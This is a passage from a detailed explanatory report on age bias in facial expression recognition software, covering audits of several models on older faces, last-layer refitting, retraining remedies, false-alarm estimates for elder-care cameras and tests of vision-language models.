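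Wang tested five models built on three network designs. QCS and POSTER++ were each tested in two versions, one for each of two sets of training pictures, and NLA was tested in one. During training, QCS compares four faces at a time to separate signs of an expression from incidental features such as lighting. POSTER++ combines a face's appearance with the positions of its landmarks, and NLA gives less weight to training pictures with doubtful labels.

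The smaller training set, RAF-DB, has 15,339 internet photographs in the subset that most researchers use, each labelled by about 40 people. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (Xu, White and colleagues, 2020) found that only 3.2 per cent of the test pictures show someone aged 70 or over, and that the training pictures have a similar mix of ages. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) built the larger set, AffectNet, by entering 1,250 emotion-related phrases, such as "joyful girl" and "astonished senior", into three search engines. Twelve annotators then labelled about 450,000 of the pictures, but most pictures got a label from only one of them. Software estimated an average age of 33 in a sample of the faces, with 13.75 per cent aged 50 or over.

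### Accuracy by age

All five models did worse on older faces.

| Model | Training set | Young | Middle-aged | Older | Age gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS | AffectNet | 92.0% | 84.8% | 78.2% | −13.7 |
| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 89.2% | 82.4% | 77.5% | −11.7 |
| QCS | RAF-DB | 77.7% | 68.6% | 62.6% | −15.2 |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 74.3% | 67.3% | 60.7% | −13.6 |
| NLA | RAF-DB | 61.5% | 55.8% | 46.8% | −14.7 |

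With 57 older people in the audit, the gaps in accuracy between young and older faces are uncertain by four or five percentage points either way, but chance is very unlikely to explain any of them. Much of the drop in accuracy has already happened by middle age. Even the best model misreads 22 in 100 older faces, compared with 8 in 100 young ones.

A bigger network did not help with the age gap. The three RAF-DB models range from 11.7 million to 82.9 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but their gaps differ by at most 1.5 points. Changing the training set moved accuracy on older faces by 15 to 17 points, while switching between QCS and POSTER++ moved it by less than two. But changing the training set did not significantly change the gap, so a buyer who chose the more accurate model would get better readings of older people, though still less accurate ones than of younger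 people. The gap also remained after Wang's checks on image quality and cropping.

Two other audits also found that systems did worse on older faces. Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022), in *Female, white, 27?*, tested two systems on collections of faces coded for muscle movements. Age was the strongest bias they found. The systems did best on people under 34, and performance dropped sharply for older people. A baseline model from Xu and colleagues was 60.8 per cent accurate for people aged 70 and over and 74.9 per cent accurate for those aged 20 to 39. That gap of 14 points is close to Wang's, and it comes from everyday internet pictures. But it depends on only 92 older faces, three of them fearful, so a different answer on one fearful face could change the group's score by almost five points.

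### Two patterns of error

The AffectNet models did worse on older faces mainly when the expression was neutral. POSTER++ recognised 90.5 per cent of young adults' neutral faces but 29.8 per cent of older adults'. For QCS, the figures were 94.8 and 32.5 per cent. On average, the two models labelled 62 per cent of older adults' neutral faces sad or angry. POSTER++ labelled 34 per cent sad and 29 per cent angry, and QCS labelled 30 per cent sad and 31 per cent angry. Recall for the other expressions differed by 13 points or less between the age groups.

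The RAF-DB models instead had more trouble recognising disgust, fear and anger in older faces. Their recall for neutral faces fell by only 5 to 14 points. All five models recognised happiness almost perfectly at every age.

FACES contains equal numbers of each expression, but people at home look neutral most of the time, so the overall accuracy figures understate the problem with the AffectNet models. Wang's numbers imply that QCS, which averaged 78.2 per cent on older people's faces overall, recognised about 87 per cent of the non-neutral ones. If 90 per cent of faces were neutral, its accuracy on older people would drop to about 38 per cent. The same calculation gives 94 or 95 per cent for young people, so the age gap would grow from 14 points in the studio to more than 55 at home. The AffectNet models were more accurate than the RAF-DB models on older adults in Wang's test, but in a home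 camera a RAF-DB model might well cause fewer false alarms, while missing more anger.

Calibration also differed by training set. Wang measured it with expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A score of 0 is perfect.

| Model | Young faces | Older faces |
|---|---|---|
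| QCS, RAF-DB | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| NLA, RAF-DB | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Both AffectNet models | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

A score of 0.30 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average. POSTER++ was right on 60.7 per cent of older faces, so if the whole gap was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 91 per cent. An alert rule that relied on that confidence would do little to protect older people.

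The AffectNet models look much safer here, but their good scores also depend on the equal mix of expressions. When such a model answers "sad" with 70 per cent confidence, it may be right about 70 per cent of the time in a set where sad faces are as common as neutral ones, but it would be right far less often in a home where neutral faces vastly outnumber sad ones.

### How much comes from the faces

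Older faces might be inherently harder to read, which would limit what better software could achieve. Wang measured this in two ways, without using any of the five models.

In the human ratings, people chose the intended expression for 85 per cent of young faces and 76 per cent of older ones, a gap of 8.6 points. Older raters did no better on faces of their own age. Kim, Bryant and colleagues give human accuracy on these photographs as at least 95 per cent, which exaggerates how far the commercial systems, at 68 per cent, fall short of people.

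The other was a simple classifier. Software located 68 points on each face, and Wang recorded how far they had moved from their positions in the same person's neutral photograph. The classifier used only those movements, with no information about skin, to tell the five emotional expressions apart. It was right 87.1 per cent of the time when trained and tested on young people, and 78.8 per cent when trained and tested on older people. The gap of 8.3 percentage points is close to the human one, although the point locations were noisy, with errors about a third as large as the movements. Part of the reason may be that older adults varied more in how they posed anger, fear and happiness, but these age differences were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

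People and a geometric rule both score eight or nine points lower on older faces than on young ones. The models don't lose similar amounts on the same expressions, which suggests that their difficulty is different. For this comparison, Wang removed "surprise" from the models' possible answers because the raters weren't given that option.

| Expression | RAF-DB models | AffectNet models | People |
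|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −37.3 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −30.5 | −1.3 | −13.1 |
| Anger | −18.7 | +2.2 | −11.4 |
| Neutral | −9.7 | −60.7 | −11.3 |
| Sadness | −1.3 | −10.5 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | −0.3 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| All | −16.3 | −11.7 | −8.6 |

The overall gaps in the bottom row are fairly close, particularly for the AffectNet models, but the neutral row makes it hard to believe that the faces explain most of the problem. The AffectNet models also misread 56 per cent of the older neutral faces that at least nine in ten raters got right. Wang estimates that the difficulty people had with each photograph accounts for 29 per cent of the AffectNet models' age effect on neutral faces, and for almost none of the RAF-DB models' effect on anger, disgust and fear.

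### Refitting the final layer

Wang then looked for the fault inside the networks. The early layers of a network turn a face into a list of numbers called features. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each expression. A network could fail on older faces because its features miss something important, or because its final layer weights good features incorrectly.

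To separate the two, Wang froze everything except the final layer and trained a new final layer on FACES photographs of 36 people. The 36 were all young in one version, all older in another, and half young and half older in a third. Wang tested each version on people who were not in the training set, and repeated the test over 20 random divisions of the participants.

| Model | Original, older faces | Refitted on young, older faces | Refitted on older, older faces | Refitted on young, young faces |
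|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS, AffectNet | 78.2% | 87.8% | 93.9% | 98.5% |
| POSTER++, AffectNet | 77.5% | 86.6% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| QCS, RAF-DB | 62.6% | 78.2% | 89.1% | 96.6% |
| POSTER++, RAF-DB | 60.7% | 73.7% | 87.4% | 94.7% |
| NLA, RAF-DB | 46.8% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.2% |

When the final layer was refitted on young faces, the models were 11 to 21 points less accurate on older people than on young ones. When it was refitted on older faces, the difference ranged from 4.1 points worse on older people to 1.2 points better. Refitting on an equal mix of young and older faces kept 76 to 94 per cent of the benefit for older people. Wang concludes that the models' features already contain the information needed to read older faces and that the deficit is in the final layer.

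There is a precedent for this in pictures of birds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a network trained to tell water birds from land birds, using pictures in which 95 per cent of the birds had a matching background of water or land. On the hardest combinations of bird and background, the network was right 73.8 per cent of the time, but when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it was right 93.7 per cent of the time. It had learned what the birds look like but was giving too much weight to the background. A network that reads faces might likewise give too much weight to a fold beside the mouth as a sign of sadness.

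The result is strong, but refitting on young FACES photographs alone raised QCS (AffectNet) from 78.2 to 87.8 per cent on older faces. That 9.6-point gain is larger than the 6.1 points it gained from using older people's photographs, and the same pattern holds for four of the five models. Some of the rise comes from removing "surprise" as a possible answer, but much of it probably comes from adapting to posed studio pictures. The original final layers were therefore a poor match for the FACES photographs as well as for older faces.

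Another reason the gap nearly disappeared is that the layer had learned from older people, which gave older faces an advantage over young ones. When each age group gets a layer trained on its own age, older faces still score 4 to 11 points lower. That is close to the 8.3 points the geometric classifier lost in the same kind of comparison, which suggests that refitting removes most of the problem that comes from the models and leaves the part that comes from the faces.

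Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer of a model for medical images could improve results for the group with the lowest accuracy, but the model could still rely on misleading cues. A layer refitted on 36 people in one Berlin studio may have picked up features of that studio, and Wang did not test it anywhere else. Other ways of correcting the models, such as retraining more of the network, also need testing elsewhere.

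### Wrinkles, muscles and training data

Wang's experiment locates the fault without explaining how it got there. Researchers have proposed three main causes.

Wrinkles are the oldest of the proposed explanations. *Facial age affects emotional expression decoding*, a 2014 review, argues that wrinkles, folds and sagging muscle probably affect how people interpret an older face. In *Through a glass darkly*, Freudenberg, Adams and colleagues (2015) tested the idea on 36 pictures of neutral faces from FACES. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated the older faces angrier than the young ones (1.28 against 0.85) and also happier (0.68 against 0.28). A program that measures action units gave the older faces a lower probability of being neutral and higher probabilities of sadness, disgust and happiness. Poor muscle control is an unlikely explanation, because nobody in these pictures was trying to make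 an expression. AffectNet cannot be the whole explanation either, because it was published two years after this study.

Grondhuis, Jimmy and colleagues (2021), in *Having Difficulties Reading the Facial Expression of Older Individuals?*, blame the muscles more than the wrinkles. They used the phone app FaceApp to make 20 young people from FACES look old and 20 older people look young, then asked 28 students to name the expressions. The odds in their simpler statistical model work out at the following accuracies:

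| Faces shown | Correct answers, approximately |
|---|---|
| Young | 86% |
| Young, made to look old | 84% |
| Old | 76% |
| Old, made to look young | 64% |

Adding artificial wrinkles to faces lowered scores by only two points, compared with a ten-point drop for faces that were actually old. The researchers concluded that ageing muscles make expressions harder to read and that wrinkles matter less. But if wrinkles did any harm, removing them should have raised scores. Instead, scores fell by another 12 points, most likely because the app smoothed away part of the expression along with the wrinkles. If so, the small effect of adding wrinkles is hard to trust too, because the filter itself can distort expressions.

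Measurements of movement do not fit the muscle theory well. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Computer-Analyzed Facial Expressions with Age*, filmed 56 older and 113 younger Koreans posing expressions. Their software measured stronger action units in the older group, particularly on angry, sad and neutral faces. Some of that difference may be an error, because the software could have mistaken a fold in a neutral face for a muscle contraction. Wang measured intensity without using any of the five models, by how much each face changed from the same person's neutral photograph. When expressions were equally strong, the models still misread older faces 1.3 to 2.4 times as often as young ones. Weak expressions therefore cannot explain the age gap, although older muscles may still produce differently shaped expressions.

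Wang goes too far in saying that the results contradict the wrinkle explanation. The geometric classifier lost 8.3 points without using any images of skin, so wrinkles cannot be the only reason older faces are harder to classify. But that classifier did not have to recognise neutral faces, which is where the AffectNet models fail worst. The audit did not test whether removing the wrinkles from those pictures would change the labels.

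A shortage of training pictures fits the RAF-DB models' errors well, since they lost most on fear, disgust and anger. In the test set, Xu and colleagues counted 37 happy, 22 neutral and 13 sad faces aged 70 or over, but only eight disgusted, three angry and three fearful ones. The training set is four times as large with a similar mix, so a model would have learned fear in old age from about a dozen faces.

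A shortage of older neutral faces is a less convincing explanation for AffectNet. It has about 80,000 neutral faces, and if 13.75 per cent of them show people aged 50 or over, that is roughly 11,000 examples, although nobody has counted how many are over 70. The labels may be the bigger problem. When two annotators judged the same AffectNet picture and one called it neutral, the other agreed only 50.8 per cent of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) found that annotators label younger faces "happy" more often than older faces with the same muscle movements. If they also tended to label older resting faces sad or angry, a network trained on those labels would learn to do the same. That would explain why the AffectNet models exaggerate a mistake that people also make, but no one has checked AffectNet's older neutral faces for this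 labelling bias.

To settle the matter, Wang would have had to retrain the final layers on the original pictures in controlled mixes of ages, but licences restrict access to both sets. All five networks also began as face-recognition networks trained on the same picture collection, MS-Celeb-1M, which might contribute to the gap or hide part of it.

### From an error rate to false alarms

These figures come from posed photographs, which limits how far they apply at home. Everyday expressions are weaker and more mixed than the prototypical ones in FACES, so accuracy would probably be lower for all ages, and the age gap could be wider or narrower. Results for neutral faces may carry over better, because sitting still in a chair is similar to holding still for a photographer. But people at home also look down, chew and talk, whereas everyone in FACES looked straight into the camera.

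A hypothetical example shows why the neutral faces matter so much. A camera takes 1,000 images of one older person's face over a week. The face is neutral in 900 of them, sad or angry in 50, and shows something else in the other 50, which the example ignores. The software flags any face it labels sad or angry, and it catches 80 per cent of the truly sad or angry faces.

| | Error rate for older faces | Error rate for young faces |
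|---|---|---|
| True flags (80% of 50) | 40 | 40 |
| False flags from 900 neutral faces | 558 | at most about 66 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 7% | about 38% or more |

The 558 is 62 per cent of 900. The young figure is an upper limit because it counts every misread neutral face as sad or angry, although some were misread as other expressions. At the older rate, a daughter who checked 15 flags would find, on average, one moment when her mother had looked sad or angry, and even then her mother might not have felt that way. If the error rate at home were 20 per cent, about a third of Wang's figure, there would still be 180 false flags for every 40 true ones.

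A manufacturer would not send a message for each flag, but would combine many readings, as the living-room camera does. Averaging shrinks only the last of the three parts of each reading:

reading = what the face shows + persistent error + random error

Suppose the software misreads a woman's neutral face 62 per cent of the time and each of 4,500 frames is an independent trial. The share of frames it misreads will then almost certainly fall within two percentage points of 62 per cent, far above the living-room camera's threshold of 15 per cent. More video would bring the share closer to 62 per cent without correcting the error.

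Wang's figures do not show whether the models misread every older person some of the time or some people nearly all of the time. In either case, alerts based on a daily average would not help a carer decide whom to visit. If the errors are spread across everyone, the average would flag everyone. If they are concentrated in particular people, it would flag about six in ten every day and the rest rarely.

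### Comparing people with themselves

A developer could reply that the software should learn each person's baseline and report only departures from it. Subtracting the baseline cancels the persistent error in the sum above. The film-clip experiments in the previous section support this idea, because facial readings tracked changes within one person better than differences between people.

Wang's geometric classifier also supports this. It used each person's own neutral photograph as a baseline, and a version trained on young people scored 75.9 per cent on older ones, only 2.9 points below the version trained on older people. The refitted final layers had no such baseline, and they lost 6 to 14 points when trained on young faces instead of older ones. The two tasks were not identical, but a baseline does seem to help a rule carry over from one age to another. However, the 8.3-point gap between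 young and older faces remained even when the classifier had each person's actual neutral face.

A larger problem is that subtraction does not restore lost sensitivity. Suppose a woman looks sad or angry in 5 per cent of frames on an ordinary day and 25 per cent on a bad one, and neutral in the rest. The software still detects 80 per cent of the sad and angry faces.

| Misreading of neutral faces | Flagged on an ordinary day | Flagged on a bad day | Difference |
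|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (older rate) | 62.9% | 66.5% | 3.6 points |
| 7.3% (young rate, upper limit) | 11.0% | 25.5% | 14.5 points |

Even after subtracting the baseline of 62.9 per cent, a fivefold increase in sad and angry faces shows up as a change of only 3.6 points, because the software gives most neutral faces the same label as sad ones. An afternoon facing a bright window might change the figure by more than that.

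Developers could recover some of the signal by using the network's features or raw scores instead of its labels, since the refitting experiment suggests that the information is there. To use it for one person, though, they would ideally have labelled examples of that person looking sad, angry and neutral. *Progressive Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Personalized Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) notes that such labels are often unavailable outside the laboratory, and few people would agree to be made miserable on camera during an installation visit.

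A short neutral video is easier to get, but training on it can make a model less accurate. Sharafi, Ollivier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data*, adapted a pain-recognition model to individuals using only neutral footage. The model became biased towards classifying faces as neutral, and was much less accurate on expressions of pain than the unadapted version. In an elder-care product, this would mean fewer false alarms but more missed distress, and the product might seem better because it raised fewer alarms. The researchers' solution is to generate images of the person with the missing expressions, using expressions from other people's faces. This outperformed other adaptation methods on three collections of pain and stress recordings. It is unclear whether the borrowed expressions match those an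 82-year-old makes, given how much older people in FACES seemed to differ from one another.

A baseline recording of a person's neutral face is also of limited use with the RAF-DB models. Their main fault is failing to recognise anger, fear and disgust, and the baseline does not show which of the person's other expressions the software will miss.

Someone also has to decide when to record the baseline. If a man has been depressed for months when the camera arrives, the system will treat his low mood as normal and not flag it. Updating the baseline every month would let a slow decline pass unnoticed, because each month would look much like the one before. If the system never updated it, getting new dentures or losing a few kilograms could register as a change of mood.

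## Retraining models to read older faces better

A personal baseline corrects the software after it is installed, but developers can also retrain the network beforehand. Wang refitted only the final layer, using photographs from the same studio as the test photographs. In *Bridging the gap in FER*, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) retrained whole networks on internet photographs and tested them on studio photographs not used in training.

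The group works at the University of the Balearic Islands, and three of its four members also wrote the review of 31 studies discussed earlier. They had little earlier research to build on. The review covered 2015 to September 2024, and according to Wang its search of five databases returned 285 records, but only six of the studies it included had looked at the effect of age.

### Ages for 257,168 faces

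AffectNet does not record ages, so the researchers estimated them with a network called MiVOLO. They first removed duplicates, pictures labelled "contempt", and pictures with no detectable face or an uncertain label, which left 257,168 pictures. They stored each estimated age beside the picture's expression label.

MiVOLO's age estimates are off by about five years on average. If its errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, it would place about a fifth of 65-year-olds below 60, where the study's older group begins, and about a fifth of 55-year-olds above 60. The older group would then include some middle-aged faces and miss some older ones.

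Five years is also an average across all ages, and the errors are larger for older people. *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, 2026) tested 34 age estimators on 1,100 pictures. MiVOLO's average error was 5.1 years, but every model was least accurate for children under five and people aged 65 and over. *Mitigating Aging Bias in Facial Expression Recognition through Subgroup-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepFace, an older program, had an average error of 4.3 years for people in their thirties and 27 years for people in their seventies, whom it usually estimated to be much younger. MiVOLO is far more accurate, but nobody can check its accuracy on AffectNet's older faces because their true ages are unknown.

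### Three ways to use an age

The simplest remedy leaves the network's structure alone and changes the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. For one picture, the standard loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The researchers multiplied this by a weight that depends on how common the picture's combination of expression and age group is:

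weight = *N*min / *N*(expression, age group)

Here *N*(expression, age group) is the number of training pictures with that combination, and *N*min is the number in the rarest combination. With invented numbers:

| Combination | Pictures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Happy adults | 80,000 | 0.0025 |
| Neutral adults | 50,000 | 0.004 |
| Neutral older people | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| Fearful older people | 200 | 1 |

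In every row, the number of pictures times the weight is 200, so each combination has the same total influence. If the network gives a neutral face only a 25 per cent chance of being neutral, the unweighted loss is 1.39. After weighting, the loss is 0.069 for an older person and 0.0055 for a younger adult, so the mistake on the older face changes the network 12.5 times as much. The drawback is that labelling errors in the smaller groups also count for more. One wrongly labelled picture among the 200 of fearful older people has as much influence as 400 wrongly labelled pictures of happy adults.

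The second remedy trains the network to predict age as well as expression. It adds an output layer for age, and the loss becomes a weighted sum of the expression loss and the squared error of the predicted age in years. The network can do well on both tasks only if its shared features carry information about ageing, which in principle helps it tell a fold caused by age from one caused by a frown. Other researchers have used a similar two-task design to remove information about age from the features. Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that this makes sense in hiring or insurance, where age should not count, but that a network that reads expressions needs to detect age to compensate for it.

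In the third remedy, the network receives the person's age as an input. The researchers compressed the features from the picture, attached the age as one extra number, and passed the result to the final layer. That layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for sadness becomes:

score = contribution of the face + *v* × age + constant

Training sets the value of *v*. If the network tends to label older faces as sad, a negative *v* lowers the sadness score of every 80-year-old by the same amount. This applies equally to an 80-year-old whose mouth turns down at rest and to one who is sad, so any improvement in telling them apart has to come from the features. This version also needs the person's age whenever it reads a face. That is easy to provide in the home of someone who lives alone, where a relative can enter her date of birth, and harder in the day room of a care home.

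The researchers also used age weighting in the second and third remedies because it improved the results, so those results do not show how much predicting age or supplying it would help without the weighting.

### Results on older faces

The team applied each remedy to three networks: MobileNetV3, with 5.5 million parameters, and Swin and ConvNeXt, with about 88 million each. They also trained an unmodified baseline for each network and repeated the training five times per version, for a total of 60 runs. The baseline already gave more weight to rare expressions, so the comparison tests what information about age adds.

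The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Recall is the share of faces showing an expression that the software catches, and precision is the share of its labels for that expression that are right. If software catches 80 of 100 sad faces and wrongly labels 40 other faces sad, its recall is 0.80, its precision is 0.67 and its F1 score is 0.73. The table averages the scores for six expressions, leaving out surprise.

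| Remedy | Network | Older, before | Older, after | Change, adults | Change, children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-weighted loss | ConvNeXt | 0.753 | 0.814 | +0.008 | −0.012 |
| Age-weighted loss | Swin | 0.754 | 0.804 | +0.016 | +0.015 |
| Age-weighted loss | MobileNetV3 | 0.733 | 0.762 | −0.027 | −0.021 |
| Predicting age | ConvNeXt | 0.753 | 0.794 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Predicting age | Swin | 0.754 | 0.751 | +0.010 | +0.037 |
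| Predicting age | MobileNetV3 | 0.733 | 0.780 | −0.021 | −0.014 |
| Age as input | ConvNeXt | 0.753 | 0.798 | +0.002 | +0.004 |
| Age as input | Swin | 0.754 | 0.782 | −0.003 | −0.009 |
| Age as input | MobileNetV3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | −0.019 | −0.022 |

Eight of the nine combinations read older faces better after retraining. The simplest remedy produced the best result, and with ConvNeXt it narrowed the gap between adults under 60 and older people from 0.092 to 0.038. The small network's gains came with lower scores for both younger groups under every remedy, while the large networks' scores for those groups rose in some cases and fell in others. A camera that processes video on the device would probably use a small network, but a loss on younger faces hardly matters if the camera only watches an 82-year-old.

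The gains were concentrated in two expressions. For ConvNeXt with age weighting, the results on older faces were:

| Expression | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Far below the younger groups; often labelled sad or angry | Largest gain |
| Sadness | Below the younger groups; often labelled disgusted | Clear gain |
| Fear | Better than in the younger groups | Slightly worse; more often labelled surprised |
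| Anger | Close to the younger groups | Slightly worse |
| Disgust | Close to the younger groups | Slightly worse |
| Happiness | High at all ages | Little change |

The average rose by 0.061, or 0.37 in total across the six expressions. Since three expressions got slightly worse and happiness had little room to improve, neutral and sadness must have gained nearly 0.2 each on average. Improving these two is most useful because neutral faces misread as sad or angry would cause most of a home camera's false alarms, but the camera would also miss a little more anger and fear. Swin with age weighting avoided this loss and held steady or improved slightly on fear, disgust and anger.

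All the older faces in the test came from FACES, the set Wang used, with 114 pictures per expression. Results varied little across the five training runs, but every run was tested on the same 57 people in the same studio, so the consistency doesn't show how well the models would read other older people's faces. Gaya-Morey and colleagues considered adding another collection, Lifespan, but it had only nine sad older faces, 12 angry ones, and none showing fear or disgust.

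The test pictures of adults under 60 came from five databases and those of children from four, so part of the gap between age groups could reflect differences between databases. Wang found a gap within FACES alone, so these differences probably don't explain all of it. Comparing results before and after retraining avoids the problem because the test pictures of older people stayed the same.

The weighting has a side effect that does not show up on a balanced test set. Giving every combination equal influence trains the network as if every expression were equally common, and the baseline's weights for rare expressions already pushed it in that direction. Suppose a network gives a face a 45 per cent chance of being sad and a 40 per cent chance of being neutral. If the person looks neutral 90 per cent of the time and sad 2 per cent of the time, a developer can multiply each probability by the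 expression's real frequency, which gives 0.009 for sad and 0.36 for neutral, so the label changes to neutral. This correction takes almost no computation and would prevent many false alarms, but someone has to know roughly how often the person looks sad, and the software would miss more faint expressions of sadness.

### What the saliency maps show

A saliency map shows which parts of a face affect a network's output. The software calculates how much the score for an expression would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the most influential pixels. Gaya-Morey and colleagues fitted these maps to a common face shape and averaged them for each expression and age group.

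The baseline maps for sadness, anger and neutral all highlighted the forehead, eyes and corners of the lips. Faces also crease in these places with age, which may be why the network confused the three expressions in older people. After age weighting, the brows and the edges of the mouth became more prominent in ConvNeXt's map for sadness in older faces. The researchers suggest that such shifts partly explain the improvement.

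Their own maps only partly support this. Recognition of neutral faces improved most, yet the neutral maps hardly changed in any of the three networks. Swin also got better at recognising sadness with little change in its sadness map. A map shows which areas of a face a network is sensitive to, but not how those areas affect its answer. A crease between the brows could count as evidence of anger before retraining and as a normal feature of an older face afterwards, and the two maps would look alike. That would fit Wang's finding that the fault lies mostly in how the final layer weights the features.

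The maps also do not test whether wrinkles cause the errors. Averaging hides how the network processes individual faces, such as those with an unusual brow or a scar.

### Other remedies from 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues changed the mix of training pictures instead of the loss function. They trained one network on 15,000 AffectNet pictures in the original mix of ages, where an estimated 6 per cent showed people aged 65 to 84 and 0.3 per cent showed people aged 85 or over. They trained a second network on 12,973 pictures, with 3,000 from each of the four younger age groups and 973 of people aged 85 or over.

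| Estimated age | Accuracy, original mix | Accuracy, balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 67.7% | 66.3% |
| 18–39 | 69.0% | 68.2% |
| 40–64 | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| 65–84 | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| 85 and over | 64.9% | 69.3% |

The oldest group seems to benefit most. Its accuracy also varied much less across the five rounds of testing, with the standard deviation falling from 14 points to 2.5. The researchers take this as a sign of more stable learning, but the larger number of test pictures explains it just as well. The original mix had only 45 pictures of this group (0.3 per cent of 15,000), or nine per round, and chance alone would make accuracy on nine pictures vary by about 16 points. With about 195 pictures per round in the balanced mix, that falls to about three points. The gain of 4.4 points is also smaller than the uncertainty in a score based on 45 pictures. Balancing the ages may well help,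 but this experiment is too small to show it.

The team's main proposal is age-dependent augmentation, or training on altered copies of pictures, with more alterations to older faces. Pictures of people under 65 got ordinary flips, crops and small changes in brightness. Older faces also got rotations of up to 25 degrees, blurring, stronger contrast around the eyes and mouth, and elastic warping to imitate differences in facial muscles. The retrained network recognised 65 per cent of sad faces, while the baseline had missed almost all of them. However, the retrained network had also learned from a different and better balanced set of pictures, so the augmentation may account for little of the improvement. The baseline's test set contained only a few happy and sad faces of people aged 65 or over, so the experiment gives no reliable measure of the improvement for older people.

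*Transfer Learning Through Adaptive Fine-Tuning and Attention Mechanism Framework* (2025) reports a much higher figure, 95.5 per cent on the older people in FACES. Its network is a MobileNet with an added block that learns which features to amplify and which to suppress. Without that block, accuracy was 91.1 per cent. But the network was trained and tested on the same set of 684 photographs, in five rounds that each used four-fifths for training and the rest for testing. If the split was by photograph rather than by person, then for about four in five test photographs the network had already trained on the other picture of the same person making the same face. The Balearic networks scored lower, but their test was harder and gives a better indication of how software would perform on a stranger.

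### General-purpose models

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, could make this specialised training unnecessary, as they nearly have in estimating age. In Ren's comparison, 12 of them had an average error of 5.65 years without special training, compared with 9.88 years for 22 specialised models. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, also beat MiVOLO, the estimator the Balearic group used.

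General models have not shown the same advantage on expressions. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested 20 of them. Some scored above 70 per cent on RAF-DB, and the best reached about 50 per cent on AffectNet. A specialised network in *LaCoVL-FER* (2026), which includes a vision-language model, scored 93.6 per cent on RAF-DB and 68.1 per cent on AffectNet. But specialised networks have an advantage in these tests because they train on pictures from the same collections and so learn the labellers' habits.

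*Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, using four sets of acted expressions. A specialised network trained on AffectNet beat the best vision-language model on every set, by 5 to 12 percentage points, and several of the vision-language models almost never recognised fear. The vision-language models were small and open, though, and the strongest commercial ones might do better. AIMultiple, an industry research site, tested 12 models in 2026 and reported scores of 51 to 67 per cent, but it used only 70 images, which is too few to rank the models.

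None of these comparisons reports accuracy by age. As far as published work shows, nobody has tested how well general-purpose models read older people's expressions, so it is unknown whether they now outperform the retrained networks on older faces.

There are reasons to expect some of the same errors. *Reading Smiles* (2025) found that eyebrow position strongly influenced GPT-4o's judgements of emotion, and brows can sink with age. The images such models learn from may also contribute. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a huge collection of web images, found weak but consistent links between older people and anger or disgust. But older people were under-represented among sad faces, so these links would not explain a tendency to call older faces sad.

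A vision-language model has one potential advantage over a network with seven fixed labels, because it can answer that a picture doesn't give enough information. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, found that models often fail to do this. The researchers showed eight models photographs of faces and asked questions about hiring, law and health. The models routinely inferred things like illness or professional role from a face, and the weakest did so on 99 per cent of the questions that could not be answered from the picture.

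Telling such a model that the woman on camera is 82 would be easy, and it resembles the Balearic group's third remedy. A November 2026 experiment gives a reason to test this before relying on it. Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, asked 17 models to rate how pleasant 900 images were, from the perspective of a young, middle-aged or older adult, or with no age given. The images showed people, scenes, objects and animals, and 822 people had already rated them.

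With no age given, the models' ratings followed the human averages closely, with a median correlation of 0.89. When the instructions specified an older adult instead of a young one, 16 of the 17 models gave lower ratings on average. These age effects barely correlated with the human ones. After the researchers controlled for how pleasant each image was overall, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, although about 0.6 was possible given the uncertainty in the human data. The mismatch was clearest for 54 pleasant images flagged as sensitive. On a seven-point scale, the models rated these 0.85 points lower for an older viewer, but older participants rated them 0.44 points higher than younger ones did.

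The models' age effects resembled one another much more than they resembled people's, which suggests that the models share a stereotype of old age as gloomier. Giving one model human ratings of similar images helped only modestly, and the correlation on 600 new images was only 0.105. The human data are limited because only 41 of the 822 participants were 60 or older, although the result held when the researchers compared people over 50 instead.

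This experiment concerns how an imagined viewer would feel about a picture, so it does not measure whether models misread older people's faces. The network in the third remedy learned to adjust for age from labelled faces, but a general model given someone's age may rely on whatever it learned about old people in training. If it associates old age with being less happy, mentioning the woman's age could produce more false reports of sadness.

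Cost and privacy also favour specialised networks for now. Ren put the price of analysing a million images with a commercial vision-language model at 200 to 1,000 dollars in February 2026. At that rate, analysing the living-room camera's 7,200 frames a day would cost 1.44 to 7.20 dollars a day, and every frame of the woman's face would go to another company. Small open models can run at home, but they did worse than the specialised network in the comparison by Salas-Cáceres and colleagues.

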